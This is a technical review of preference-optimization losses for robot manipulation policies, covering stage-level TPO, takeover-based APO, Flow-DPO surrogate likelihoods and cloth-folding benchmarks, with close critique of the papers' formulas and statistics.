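$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stage}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[m_k(\zeta_w)-m_k(\zeta_l)\big]+\beta\lambda\big[c_k(\zeta_l)-c_k(\zeta_w)\big]\Big)\right].$$

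Leaving the costs aside, each stage has its own sigmoid, so progress in one stage can no longer offset a setback in another. In a rollout with four equally long stages, for example, β times the difference in log-ratios might be +1 in three stages and −1 in the grasp. A loss on the trajectory's average then has a margin of +0.5 and gives every step a weight of 0.38. The stage loss gives the grasp a weight of 0.73 and the other stages 0.27.

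Each step in a short stage also gets more weight, because every stage counts equally regardless of length. If reaching takes 30 steps, grasping takes 6, and their margins are equal, each grasping step has five times the weight of a reaching step. This suits manipulation, where success often depends on a brief stage.

Stages do bring back a problem that whole trajectories avoid. Summing the step-by-step equation of Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues over one stage, from state $s_a$ to state $s_b$, gives

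$$\beta\sum_{t\in\text{stage}}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = \sum_{t\in\text{stage}} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_b) - V(s_a).$$

For whole trajectories the starting value cancels because both rollouts begin in the same state, but they rarely begin the transport stage in the same state. One robot may hold the mug firmly by the handle while the other holds it loosely by the rim, and the loss then penalizes the second robot's transport movements for its poor grasp. *STARE-VLA* limits this problem by comparing a stage only between rollouts that completed the previous one, so both robots at least start transport with the mug in hand.

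The same condition gives partly successful attempts some credit. A rollout that never grasps the mug is compared with others only on reaching and grasping, so its aimless later movements are ignored. A rollout that drops the mug on the way is also compared on transport.

### The cost term and its sign

The cost should distinguish a clumsy stage from a clean one, even when both succeeded. For reaching, it is the average distance between hand and object during the stage, and for placing, the average distance between object and goal. The costs come from recorded rollouts, so they don't change as the policy trains. No gradient flows through them, and they can only strengthen or weaken a given pair's effect on the policy update.

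As printed, the formula seems to adjust each pair's weight in the wrong direction. If the rejected rollout had the higher cost, the cost term is positive, so the pair is treated as already well ordered and gets less weight. At the start of training, a cost term of +1 reduces the weight from 0.50 to 0.27. If the rejected rollout carried out the stage better, the term is negative, and training pushes harder toward the worse execution.

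An earlier method for language models uses the opposite sign. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) includes an offset in the loss because a Bradley-Terry label gives the chance of one response winning but not how much better it is. In the formula given by the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the loss subtracts an offset that grows with the difference in quality, so clearer pairs produce stronger updates. The appendix of *STARE-VLA* likewise describes its margins as directing updates toward the stages where the two trajectories differ most. The printed sign may therefore be an error that was not present in the experiments. The sign may also matter little, since with β = 0.1 and λ = 1, a difference of five centimetres changes the argument of the sigmoid by only 0.005.

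### Stages against whole trajectories

*STARE-VLA* tests the stage loss on OpenVLA and π0.5, a successor to π0, in two simulators, SimplerEnv and ManiSkill3. The models trained with plain TPO and those trained with the stage loss used the same kind of data, with 50 preference pairs per task. Each SimplerEnv task had 300 test attempts.

| Average success rate | Supervised fine-tuning | Plain TPO | Stage loss |
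|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7% | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0% | 18.0% | 20.8% |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1% | 53.6% | 60.5% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6% | 22.6% | 27.7% |

The stage loss beat plain TPO by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four comparisons. With π0.5, plain TPO made the supervised fine-tuned policy worse, while the stage loss improved it slightly.

More than two thirds of OpenVLA's gain over TPO in SimplerEnv came from one task, stacking a green block on a yellow one, where success rose from 22.7% to 43.7%. The other three tasks gained between 0.6 and 6.7 points. One would expect better credit assignment to help with stacking, which needs both a precise grasp and a precise release. The robot grasped the block in 78% of attempts, up from 53%, and once it had the block, it completed the stack 56% of the time, up from 43%.

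The gains over supervised fine-tuning are less certain than the gains over TPO. For both preference methods, the reported result is the best of about 50 checkpoints, chosen by success on the test tasks. If all the checkpoints were equally good and each evaluation used 1,200 attempts, luck alone would make the best one score about three points above the average. That is more than TPO's 2.2-point gain with OpenVLA in SimplerEnv. The comparison between the two preference methods is fairer because both had this advantage.

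TPO was also tested without much of what made *GRAPE* work. The SimplerEnv pairs came from rollouts by Octo, a different policy, so part of the training suppressed mistakes that OpenVLA may never make. Trajectories were not ranked by a detailed score, and no new ones were collected after each round. The results therefore favour the stage loss over the trajectory loss on fixed data, but they don't show whether the stage loss would beat the full *GRAPE* procedure.

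### Two obstacles to comparing actions

For single actions, the equation above compares how much better or worse off each action leaves the robot. The starting value cancels only if both actions start from the same state. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, identify the difficulty of meeting this condition as the first of two obstacles. Once a gripper has knocked over a cup, for example, nobody can easily restore the scene to try the other action. They call their method HAPO there and APO in the NeurIPS version, *Human-Assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*.

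Their second obstacle is that a token's probability does not measure physical error. The training loss for OpenVLA's movement bins treats every wrong bin the same, however far it is from the correct one. Suppose each bin is 0.16 millimetres wide. One policy gives the correct bin a probability of 0.4 and its neighbour 0.6, while another gives the correct bin 0.6 and a bin 100 places away 0.4. The second policy has the better log-probability, but its average error is over 6 millimetres, compared with about 0.1 for the first.

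### Labels from human takeovers

Xia and colleagues use the KTO loss of Ethayarajh and colleagues, which learns from actions labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. A person watches the robot work and takes over with a SpaceMouse when it runs into trouble. The last ten actions before the takeover count as bad. The person's corrections, the expert demonstrations and all the robot's other actions count as good. Each training batch consists of 50% expert actions, 25% corrections and 25% bad actions, because takeovers would otherwise be too rare to have much effect.

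With the same log-ratio $r_\theta$ and baseline $z_0$ as in KTO, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}[v], \qquad v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(r_\theta - z_0) & \text{for a good action,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0 - r_\theta) & \text{for a bad action.}\end{cases}$$

For fixed weights, this differs from the KTO loss with β = 1 only by a constant. After each round of deployment and training, the updated policy becomes the new reference.

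APO's own contribution lies in the two weights. The program decodes the policy's current prediction into a physical movement and measures its distance $l_i$ from the recorded action, adding up the absolute differences over all dimensions. It then divides by the total for the batch and sets

$$w_i = \frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j}, \qquad \lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w_i}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w_i}.$$

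A good action therefore gets more weight when the policy is still far from it, and a bad action gets more weight when the policy is still close to repeating it. If both coefficients are 5, a good action with a 30% share of the batch's error has a weight of 0.78, while one with a 2% share has a weight of 0.10. For bad actions, the same shares give weights of 0.22 and 0.90.

This only partly solves the mismatch between tokens and movements. Physical distance now determines which examples matter most, but each update still raises the probability of one exact bin and does not reward probability placed on neighbouring bins. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) puts distance into the loss, for policies that output a continuous action with Gaussian noise. The log-probability gap between two actions then contains the factor $1/\sigma^2$,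 where σ is the spread of the noise. If the spread shrinks tenfold during training, the gap can grow a hundredfold and make the gradients unstable. The method instead penalizes the squared distance between the policy's average action and the human's, and adds a second penalty that grows as the policy gets closer to the rejected action.

The ten-step rule also marks some correct actions as bad. A gripper that was open before the takeover often has to stay open afterwards, so making "open" less likely would encourage the robot to close its gripper too soon. Xia and colleagues avoid this by not penalizing the gripper token, but they make no such exception for the arm's movements. The demonstrations in their real-robot test ran at 20 actions a second, and at that rate ten steps cover half a second. If the operator takes longer than that to notice a mistake, the rule marks the mistake as good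 and penalizes only the actions that came after it.

### APO's results

In simulation, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on 300 expert demonstrations for four RoboMimic tasks and then collected 50 rollouts with takeovers for each task.

| Method | Mean | Square | Three-piece assembly | Stack three | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO | 48.0% | 32% | 46% | 54% | 60% |
| KTO | 43.5% | 32% | 46% | 52% | 48% |
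| TPO | 41.5% | 18% | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| Base policy | 40.5% | 28% | 44% | 46% | 44% |
| Weighted imitation (Sirius) | 39.5% | 38% | 34% | 52% | 34% |
| Imitation (DAgger) | 39.0% | 28% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| DPO | 37.0% | 22% | 28% | 46% | 52% |

APO had the highest mean, 7.5 points above the base policy. The printed mean for KTO appears to be wrong, since its four results average 44.5%. Using that average, the gain from reweighting is 3.5 points, nearly all from the coffee task. KTO and APO had identical results on two of the four tasks.

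Xia and colleagues describe 50 trials under three unseen seeds for each task. Every result is an even percentage, which suggests 50 trials per task in total, or 200 per method, rather than 50 per seed. The 95% interval for APO's lead over the base policy would then run from about −2 to 17 percentage points. With 50 trials per seed, it would run from about 2 to 13. In either case, APO's lead over KTO is too small to rule out chance.

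DPO's last place is weak evidence about comparing pairs of actions in general, because Xia and colleagues created the rejected actions artificially, by adding Gaussian noise to the base policy's predictions. Such an action may be harmless or may be an error the policy would never make, and in either case the policy learns nothing about its real failures.

A driving experiment supports this explanation. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, trained a simulated car on pairs of a supervisor's correction and the action the car had proposed. The supervisor was another neural network. The car succeeded in 81% of tests. When random actions replaced the car's proposals as the rejected actions, success fell to 38%, slightly below the 42% achieved by imitating the supervisor without a preference loss.

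Xia and colleagues tested a real arm on fitting a square part onto a stick, using 100 demonstrations and 20 rollouts with takeovers. They ran 20 trials per setting, so each trial accounts for five percentage points.

| Setting | Base policy | Imitation (DAgger) | TPO | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 65% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Stick in new positions | 25% | 10% | 40% | 55% |
| Different tablecloth | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
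| Stick in a different colour | 25% | 25% | 45% | 55% |

Across the four settings, APO succeeded in 45 of 80 trials, TPO in 36 and the base policy in 25. If the trials are independent, APO's lead over the base policy is statistically significant, but its lead over TPO is not. APO also did best on two further real tasks, in a test with π0-FAST, and in keeping old skills while learning new conditions. The real-robot comparison did not include plain KTO, so the evidence for the reweighting comes only from simulation.

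### Two actions from the same state

Two actions from the same state can be compared on a robot if only one of them has to be executed. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, continue to query the policy while a person controls the robot. They record each prediction without executing it and pair it with the next 30 actions the robot performs. Both action chunks start from the same state and last 1.5 seconds. The operator wears a headset that displays the policy's planned movement and can take over before anything goes wrong. The last prediction before the operator hands back control does not count as rejected, because the operator has just accepted it. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) builds similar pairs from every run of ten consecutive steps within a human correction, sampling an action chunk from the frozen policy at the state where each run starts.

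Jiang and colleagues also measured how much training on the rejected predictions helps. They trained a diffusion policy on four real tasks, either by imitating the corrections or by applying a preference loss to the corrections and rejected predictions together. In both cases, they continued training on the original demonstrations. Each average below covers 100 test attempts.

| When the operator took over | Imitation | Preference loss |
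|---|---|---|
| After seeing the planned movement | 40% | 54% |
| While watching the robot, without a preview | 37% | 31% |
| A mixture of the two | 52% | 12% |

The rejected predictions seem to have helped when the corrections came from the preview, although the 14-point difference is barely larger than chance would explain. Imitation did best with the mixture of corrections, but the preference loss did worst with it, including no successes in 25 attempts at a cooking task. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this result. The two kinds of correction may conflict. A late takeover often begins by backing away from an error, while an early one moves straight toward the goal, so opposite movements may be marked as better in similar scenes. Imitation can learn both movements, but a preference loss makes each one less likely wherever it resembles a rejected prediction.

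### How small the unit should be

Smaller units provide denser credit, but the labels rest on weaker evidence.

| Compared unit | What the label rests on | Where it is likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | The outcomes of two real attempts | At steps that did not affect the outcome |
| Stage | Two attempts that both got that far | When the attempts entered the stage in different conditions |
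| Single action or chunk | Usually one executed action and a judgement about the alternative | Where the alternative would have worked, or the correction was poor |

A takeover shows that the operator expected trouble, but not that the robot's next action would have failed, which nobody can check once the operator has taken over. The operator's action isn't always good either. *Q-OIL* (2026) scored actions by how long the task would take after them, relative to the best available action, which scores 1; higher scores are worse. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeover actions 3.16. About 30% of takeover segments had a negative progress score, meaning that by this estimate they moved the robot away from its goal, yet APO counts all such actions as good.

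Stretching one judgement over several steps adds another source of error. Cai and colleagues predict where a car would go if it kept repeating its rejected action, and assume that the supervisor's correction would also be better at each of the next $L$ predicted states. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the trained policy falls short of the supervisor by at most a quantity of order

$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}},$$

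where ε is the remaining training error, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how far the labels depart from what the supervisor would really choose, and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the labelled states differ from those the policy visits. A longer $L$ covers more of the states that matter but makes the labels less accurate. In their driving tests, success peaked at four steps, or 0.4 seconds, and fell when the label extended much further. For a nut-assembly task they used six. APO spreads its labels backward over actions the robot really took, so its best length could be different, but Xia and colleagues report results only for ten steps.

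Even with accurate labels, single actions may not be the best unit for optimization. *PAWS* (2026) first learns from preferences how good each action is, then uses those estimates to update the policy. In its experiments, updating on whole segments worked substantially better than updating one step at a time. The advantage was largest when data were scarce, because the estimates for single steps were noisiest then. Robot preference data are usually scarce. Jiang and colleagues used five correction episodes per condition, and Xia and colleagues used 20 to 50 rollouts per task. This scarcity is a reason to prefer stages or action chunks to single actions, though none of these studies compared all three units on the same data.

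## Preference losses for diffusion and flow-matching policies

DPO, TPO and KTO all rely on log-ratios, which are easy to compute for a token policy. A diffusion or flow-matching policy can generate an action quickly, but computing that action's probability takes far longer. Preference losses for these policies therefore use a surrogate likelihood, which treats a lower denoising error as a higher log-probability. The surrogate is quick to compute, but the log-ratio it gives can be far from the true one.

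### Why the exact log-probability is too expensive

A flow-matching policy turns noise into an action chunk by following its velocity field $v_\theta$. To find the probability of a given chunk $a$, one follows the field in the opposite direction, from the chunk $z_0=a$ to the noise $z_1$ it came from, and tracks how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space along the way:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a\mid x) = \log \mathcal{N}(z_1;0,I) + \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(z_t,t,x)\,dt .$$

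Here $x$ is the robot's observation and instruction, and $t$ is again the noise level, not the step in the rollout. The divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v_\theta$ sums how fast each output dimension changes with the matching input dimension. A chunk of 50 seven-dimensional actions has 350 dimensions, so an exact calculation takes 350 derivatives at each integration step, or 3,500 for ten steps. Random projections take less computation but give a noisier estimate. Either way, training would have to differentiate through the whole integration, for both chunks in the pair, at every update. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) rule this out for training in *FlowCPO*, a study of image generators, because it takes too much computation.

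Diffusion policies that add fresh noise at each step have a different problem, because many denoising paths can end at the same action chunk and the chunk's probability is an integral over all of them.

### From denoising paths to squared errors

Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023) worked out a substitute for image generators, called Diffusion-DPO. It resembles TPO, with a denoising path in place of the robot's trajectory. Write the path as $z_K, z_{K-1},\ldots,z_0=a$, from pure noise to the finished chunk. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution, so the log-ratio of a whole path is an easy sum:

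$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_{0:K}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_{0:K}\mid x)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_\theta(z_{k-1}\mid z_k,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z_{k-1}\mid z_k,x)} .$$

Four steps lead from this sum to a usable loss:

1. The reward and the KL penalty apply to the whole path instead of the finished chunk. The penalty on paths is at least as large as the penalty on chunks, so this does not loosen the constraint.
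2. The data contain finished chunks but not the paths that led to them. The program makes up a path by adding noise to the recorded chunk, as in ordinary diffusion training. The policy itself might have reached the chunk along different paths.
3. Each update uses one randomly chosen noise level instead of all $K$. Because $-\log\sigma$ is a convex function, the average of the single-level losses is at least as large as the loss computed from the full sum, so training minimizes an upper bound.
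4. Two Gaussians with the same variance differ only in their means. The expected log-ratio at one step is then proportional to $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise that the program added and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ are the two policies' estimates of it.

If the trained policy estimates the noise better than the reference, the difference is positive, and the loss treats the chunk as more probable under the trained policy than under the reference. The proportionality factor depends on the noise level, but the usual form of the loss omits it.

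Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, converted this loss to flow matching and called the result Flow-DPO. On the straight path $a_t=(1-t)a+t\epsilon$, the target velocity is $\epsilon-a$, and the noise equals $a_t+(1-t)(\epsilon-a)$. An error in the velocity therefore causes an error in the noise that is $(1-t)$ times as large, and the squared errors differ by $(1-t)^2$. With the squared velocity error

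$$e_\theta(a)=\lVert v_\theta(a_t,t,x)-(\epsilon-a)\rVert^2,$$

the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Flow-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta_t}{2}\Big(\big[e_{\text{ref}}(a_w)-e_\theta(a_w)\big]-\big[e_{\text{ref}}(a_l)-e_\theta(a_l)\big]\Big)\right)\right],\qquad \beta_t=\beta(1-t)^2 .$$

Each square bracket takes the place of a log-ratio in the original DPO loss.

Liu, Liu and colleagues found that a constant β worked better than the time-dependent $\beta_t$ they had derived. They trained a video generator with each and had a reward model compare its videos with the original generator's. With $\beta_t$, the new videos won 88% of comparisons on visual quality but only 28% on prompt matching. With a constant β, they won 91% and 68%. The same reward model had labelled the training pairs, so these win rates may be inflated, but the difference in prompt matching is large.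 A smaller $\beta_t$ keeps the policy less close to the reference model, and at $t=0.9$ the derived value is only 1% of β, so the policy can drift furthest where there is most noise. Robot researchers have adopted the constant version, including in *NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025).

### A worked example

Suppose that, for one draw of noise and one noise level, the two policies have these squared errors:

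| Chunk | Reference error | Trained error | Surrogate log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Rejected | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 |

The difference between the two surrogate log-ratios is 0.20. With a constant β of 20, the argument of the sigmoid is 10 × 0.20 = 2. The loss is 0.127, and the policy implies an 88% chance that a judge would prefer the chosen chunk.

Suppose the trained errors were 0.60 and 0.75 instead. The surrogate log-ratios would be −0.10 and −0.30, and the loss would still be 0.127, although the policy had become worse at producing the chosen chunk. Token-based DPO has the same weakness, but any probability the chosen chunk loses must go to other actions, whereas squared errors can rise for every action at once.

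### Which bound justifies the substitute

In a diffusion model, a weighted average of the denoising errors gives an upper bound on $-\log\pi_\theta(a)$, up to a constant. Call the weighted average $E_\theta(a)$ and the gap between the bound and the true value $g_\theta(a)$, which is never negative. Subtracting the reference's version gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} = \big[E_{\text{ref}}(a)-E_\theta(a)\big]+\big[g_\theta(a)-g_{\text{ref}}(a)\big].$$

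The surrogate keeps the first bracketed term and drops the second. Each gap has a known sign, but their difference can have either sign, so the surrogate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the log-ratio. It is accurate only if preference training leaves the gap roughly unchanged.

The bound also calls for particular weights. For the straight path, converting its weights to velocity errors gives $(1-t)/t$, which differs from both versions of Flow-DPO:

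| Weight on the squared velocity error | t = 0.1 (little noise) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 (mostly noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the bound, $(1-t)/t$ | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Flow-DPO as derived, $(1-t)^2$ | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Han, Liao and colleagues proved a bound that does allow constant weights. For any positive number κ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]\;\le\;\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[e_\theta(a)\big]+H+\frac{C}{4\kappa},$$

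where $H$ is the entropy of the data and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the policy's weights. The bound requires the velocity field and its derivatives to stay within fixed limits. It also requires the score of the noised data, meaning the gradient of its log-density, to stay finite on average as the noise disappears. Robot data can break this last condition. If the gripper command in every demonstration is exactly "open" or "closed", the average squared score grows like $1/t^2$ near the clean action.

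Even where the conditions hold, the bound applies to an average over a whole data set, whereas DPO requires the log-ratio of two particular chunks. The *FlowCPO* loss avoids this mismatch because it uses only averages over the chosen and the rejected data. The inequality also holds for every κ, so it doesn't determine how many units of log-probability correspond to one unit of squared error.

### Errors on individual actions

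Han, Sun and Lin (2026), in *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?*, worked out exactly what the surrogate leaves out for a single action. For a flow model in $d$ dimensions, any positive weights $w(t)$ and a small noise level δ at which the calculation stops,

$$-\log\pi_\theta(a)=\frac d2\log(2\pi e\,\delta^2)+\int_\delta^1 w(t)\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[e_\theta(a)\big]\,dt+G_\theta(a)+B_\theta(a).$$

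The first term is the same for both policies and cancels in a log-ratio. The integral is the surrogate. $B_\theta$ comes from stopping at δ instead of zero, and disappears as δ shrinks. The important remainder, $G_\theta$, is zero if the model's score error is $w(t)$ times its velocity error at every noise level.

That proportion holds when the model has learned a fixed data distribution perfectly and the weights are $(1-t)/t$. With constant weights, it generally fails even if the model is perfect. A reference policy may come close to a perfect fit after long imitation training, but the preference loss then pushes the trained policy away from that fit, so the surrogate is less reliable for the trained policy than for the reference.

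Methods such as PPO multiply rewards by the probability ratio itself, so the remainder must stay unchanged for each action. DPO only requires any change in the remainder to be equal for the chosen and rejected chunks, because the change then cancels when one log-ratio is subtracted from the other.

Han, Sun and Lin also constructed a case where the surrogate fails completely. They took a flow that turns two-dimensional Gaussian noise into two-dimensional Gaussian "actions" and added a rotation around the centre to its velocity field. The rotation changes the paths from noise to action but not the distribution of actions, so every true log-ratio is zero. The squared errors still rise, and they rise more for actions further from the centre. With constant weights and a rotation of strength 1, the error rises by 0.67 for an action at the centre and by 3.67 for one three units away. If the first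 action is the chosen one and the second the rejected one, the surrogate margin grows by 3, so preference training could lower its loss in this way without improving the robot.

The experiments used simple distributions whose true densities are known. After ordinary training on fixed data, constant weights gave log-probabilities that were wrong by 0.80 on average in one dimension and by 19.4 in 32 dimensions. The weights $(1-t)/t$ cut these errors to 0.22 and 3.0. The models were then trained on a reward, using the surrogate in PPO-style ratios. In 32 dimensions, training with constant weights reached a reward of 0.91, even though the log-ratios were wrong by almost 1,400 on average. Training with the $(1-t)/t$ weights reached only 0.21. Nobody has run the same test with DPO or with a robot's 350-dimensional action chunks, but the result suggests that training can succeed with a very inaccurate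 ratio, and that a more accurate likelihood estimate does not guarantee better training.

One reason may be that half of the loss is ordinary imitation. It lowers the denoising error on the chosen action chunk, which is how these policies are already trained, whatever that error's exact relation to the log-probability. The other half, which raises the error on the rejected chunk, is less justified because a predicted velocity can be wrong in many directions, and few of them lead from a bad grasp to a good one.

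Results on images fit this view. Han, Liao and colleagues trained an image generator either on chosen images alone or, using a flow-matching DPO loss, on pairs of chosen and rejected images. They then measured how well its images matched prompts that described several objects. When the original generator had made the training images, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.74 with chosen images alone and to 0.81 with pairs. When other generators had made them, the score was 0.67 with chosen images alone and 0.61 with pairs. The rejected images helped only when they showed mistakes that the generator itself makes.

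### What β absorbs

In the surrogate loss, β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy and also absorbs the factors that the derivation dropped: the number of denoising steps, the weight at each noise level, and the unknown scale factor between squared error and log-probability. Averaging the squared error over the 350 numbers in a chunk, instead of summing it, also makes the effective β 350 times smaller.

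Values of β from different papers are therefore hard to compare. *CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) used 0.1, the usual value for language models, and omitted the factor of one half. With the four errors from the worked example, the argument of the sigmoid would be 0.02 and the loss 0.683, only slightly below its starting value of 0.693. The sigmoid is almost a straight line at such small values, so the loss keeps pushing up the error on a rejected chunk almost as strongly as at the start, even after the policy has learned to avoid that chunk. Han, Liao and colleagues point out that such a loss can fall without limit if it lacks the sigmoid and the reference.

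A constant β also can't fully absorb the missing factor, which *CrossVLA* gives as $\lVert\epsilon-a\rVert^2\sigma^2(t)$, because this factor changes with the noise level, the noise and the action. Replacing the factor with a constant changes the relative weight of the training examples as well as the overall scale.

### Noise in the estimate, and CrossVLA's four time points

The surrogate is an average over all noise levels and noise draws, but the basic training procedure uses only one of each per update. In the worked example, the argument of the sigmoid was 2. If this is the true average and two separate draws give −1.6 and 5.6, the losses are 1.784 and 0.004. Their average is 0.894, seven times the loss of 0.127 at the true value. An unlucky draw can also make a pair the policy has already learned look badly ordered, as the first does here, and the pair then gets a weight of 0.83 in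 the update, compared with 0.004 for the second draw.

Using the same noise and noise level for both policies removes much of this randomness. The two policies are identical at the start of training, so sharing each draw makes the difference in their errors exactly zero. Sharing the draw between the chosen and rejected chunks also helps. *FlowPRO* (2026), a method for flow-matching VLAs, relies on a related property, that the contrastive gradient cancels when the two actions in a pair are identical. With a finite number of draws, this is guaranteed only if both actions receive the same noise.

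*CrossVLA* averages over four noise levels before applying the sigmoid:

$$\log\tilde p_\theta(a\mid x)=-\frac14\sum_{t\in\{0.125,\,0.375,\,0.625,\,0.875\}}\lVert v_\theta(a_t,t,x)-v_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 .$$

The four noise levels are the midpoints of equal intervals, with a small random perturbation at each training step, so every estimate covers low, medium and high noise. A fixed random seed makes the estimate repeatable, which lets the program evaluate both policies under the same conditions. Using four levels reduces the variation from the choice of noise level, but variation from the noise itself remains. Liu does not report the size of either source of variation.

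Each pair now takes 16 network evaluations, four for each chunk under each policy, compared with four in total for a single draw. This is still manageable because the images and instruction do not have to be re-encoded for every noise level. In *CrossVLA*'s timing of π0.5, that encoding took about 60 milliseconds and each denoising step about 22. Training ran stably for 500 steps on about 200 pairs per LIBERO suite, but the final success rates were identical to those in Liu's own test of the untrained baseline, so they do not show that the estimator improves a policy.

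### DPO, RPO and KTO on cloth folding

A comparison on real robots gives better evidence about how these losses perform. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) taught diffusion policies to fold cloth in the style a user prefers. The nine tasks covered three kinds of garment (trousers, sleeves and T-shirts), each folded in three ways. The trousers needed one small robot arm and the other garments needed two.

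For each task, the training data had 60 demonstrations of the folding style the user preferred and 60 of one the user did not want. The reference policy had learned the garment's third folding style from 100 demonstrations. The folding style determined each demonstration's label, so nobody compared individual attempts. All methods shared 40 of the 60 preferred demonstrations. The other 20 came from a person taking over while the method's own partly trained policy was running, so the data differed slightly between methods.

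All the preference losses used the surrogate based on noise errors. Besides DPO and KTO, the study tested two losses that take the similarity of camera images into account:

- Relative preference optimization (RPO) compares each preferred sample with every unwanted one in the batch, and gives more weight to pairs with similar camera images. At the setting used here, an image similarity of 0.95 counts about seven times as much as one of 0.65.
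- RKO, the new method in the study, is KTO with extra weight on samples whose images resemble those from the opposite group.

The baseline imitated only the preferred demonstrations, starting from a policy trained on a separate folding task. Each policy made ten attempts per task. The score is the share of picking and placing actions done correctly, so a score of 1 means a complete fold.

| Task | Imitation | DPO | RPO | KTO | RKO |
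|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers, fold 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Trousers, fold 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Trousers, fold 3 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Sleeves, fold 1 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Sleeves, fold 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Sleeves, fold 3 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| T-shirt, fold 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
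| T-shirt, fold 2 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| T-shirt, fold 3 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

RKO did best on four tasks, KTO on three and RPO on two. Among the three established losses, KTO had the highest average. DPO did no better than imitation on average and was worse on four of the nine tasks. Only RKO beat the baseline on every task, although Moletta and colleagues write that the preference methods did so consistently.

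Scores varied widely between attempts. RKO led imitation by an average of 0.13 (95% interval about 0.03 to 0.22), and KTO led DPO by 0.11 (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.20). These intervals assume that all attempts are independent. RKO's lead of 0.03 over KTO could easily be due to chance, as could KTO's lead over RPO.

DPO's poor result may be due to how the data were paired. The preferred and unwanted samples in each pair come from different demonstrations, so the cloth and the arms are in different positions, and the normalizer in the DPO derivation no longer cancels. RPO reduces this problem by favouring pairs with similar images, and KTO does not use pairs. KTO also outperformed DPO in the RoboMimic test by Xia and colleagues, but the rejected actions in that test were artificial. Neither study therefore tested DPO on well-matched pairs of the policy's own behaviour.

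The printed loss formulas may not match what the code computed. Minimizing the KTO and RKO losses as printed would raise the error on preferred samples and teach the policy the wrong fold, so the code presumably used the opposite sign. The DPO and RPO losses have the correct sign, but as printed they give the most weight to pairs the policy already orders correctly, which could also have hurt DPO if the code did the same. The preference-trained checkpoints were chosen by the gap in surrogate reward between preferred and unwanted demonstrations, which can widen even while the policy gets worse at the preferred fold.

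A second experiment varied the number of preferred demonstrations from 20 to 95 on one trouser task and one sleeve task. RKO usually beat imitation, but it did worst of all methods on the trousers with 20 demonstrations, and KTO beat it on the sleeves with 35 and with 65. Removing the similarity weights made RKO consistently worse. Part of that difference may come from chance variation between training runs, because RKO without the weights is almost the same loss as KTO, which had matched or beaten full RKO on several tasks. Counting a score of at least 0.75 as a success, Moletta and colleagues estimated the probability that RKO is better than imitation as 87% for the trousers and 70% for the sleeves.

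## Preference pairs made by automatic scoring

In most of this work, a program scores each behaviour and labels the higher-scoring one as chosen, instead of a person watching two behaviours and choosing one. The main reason is that human preferences take a long time to collect. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that collecting 200 human rankings for a single task took about a day.

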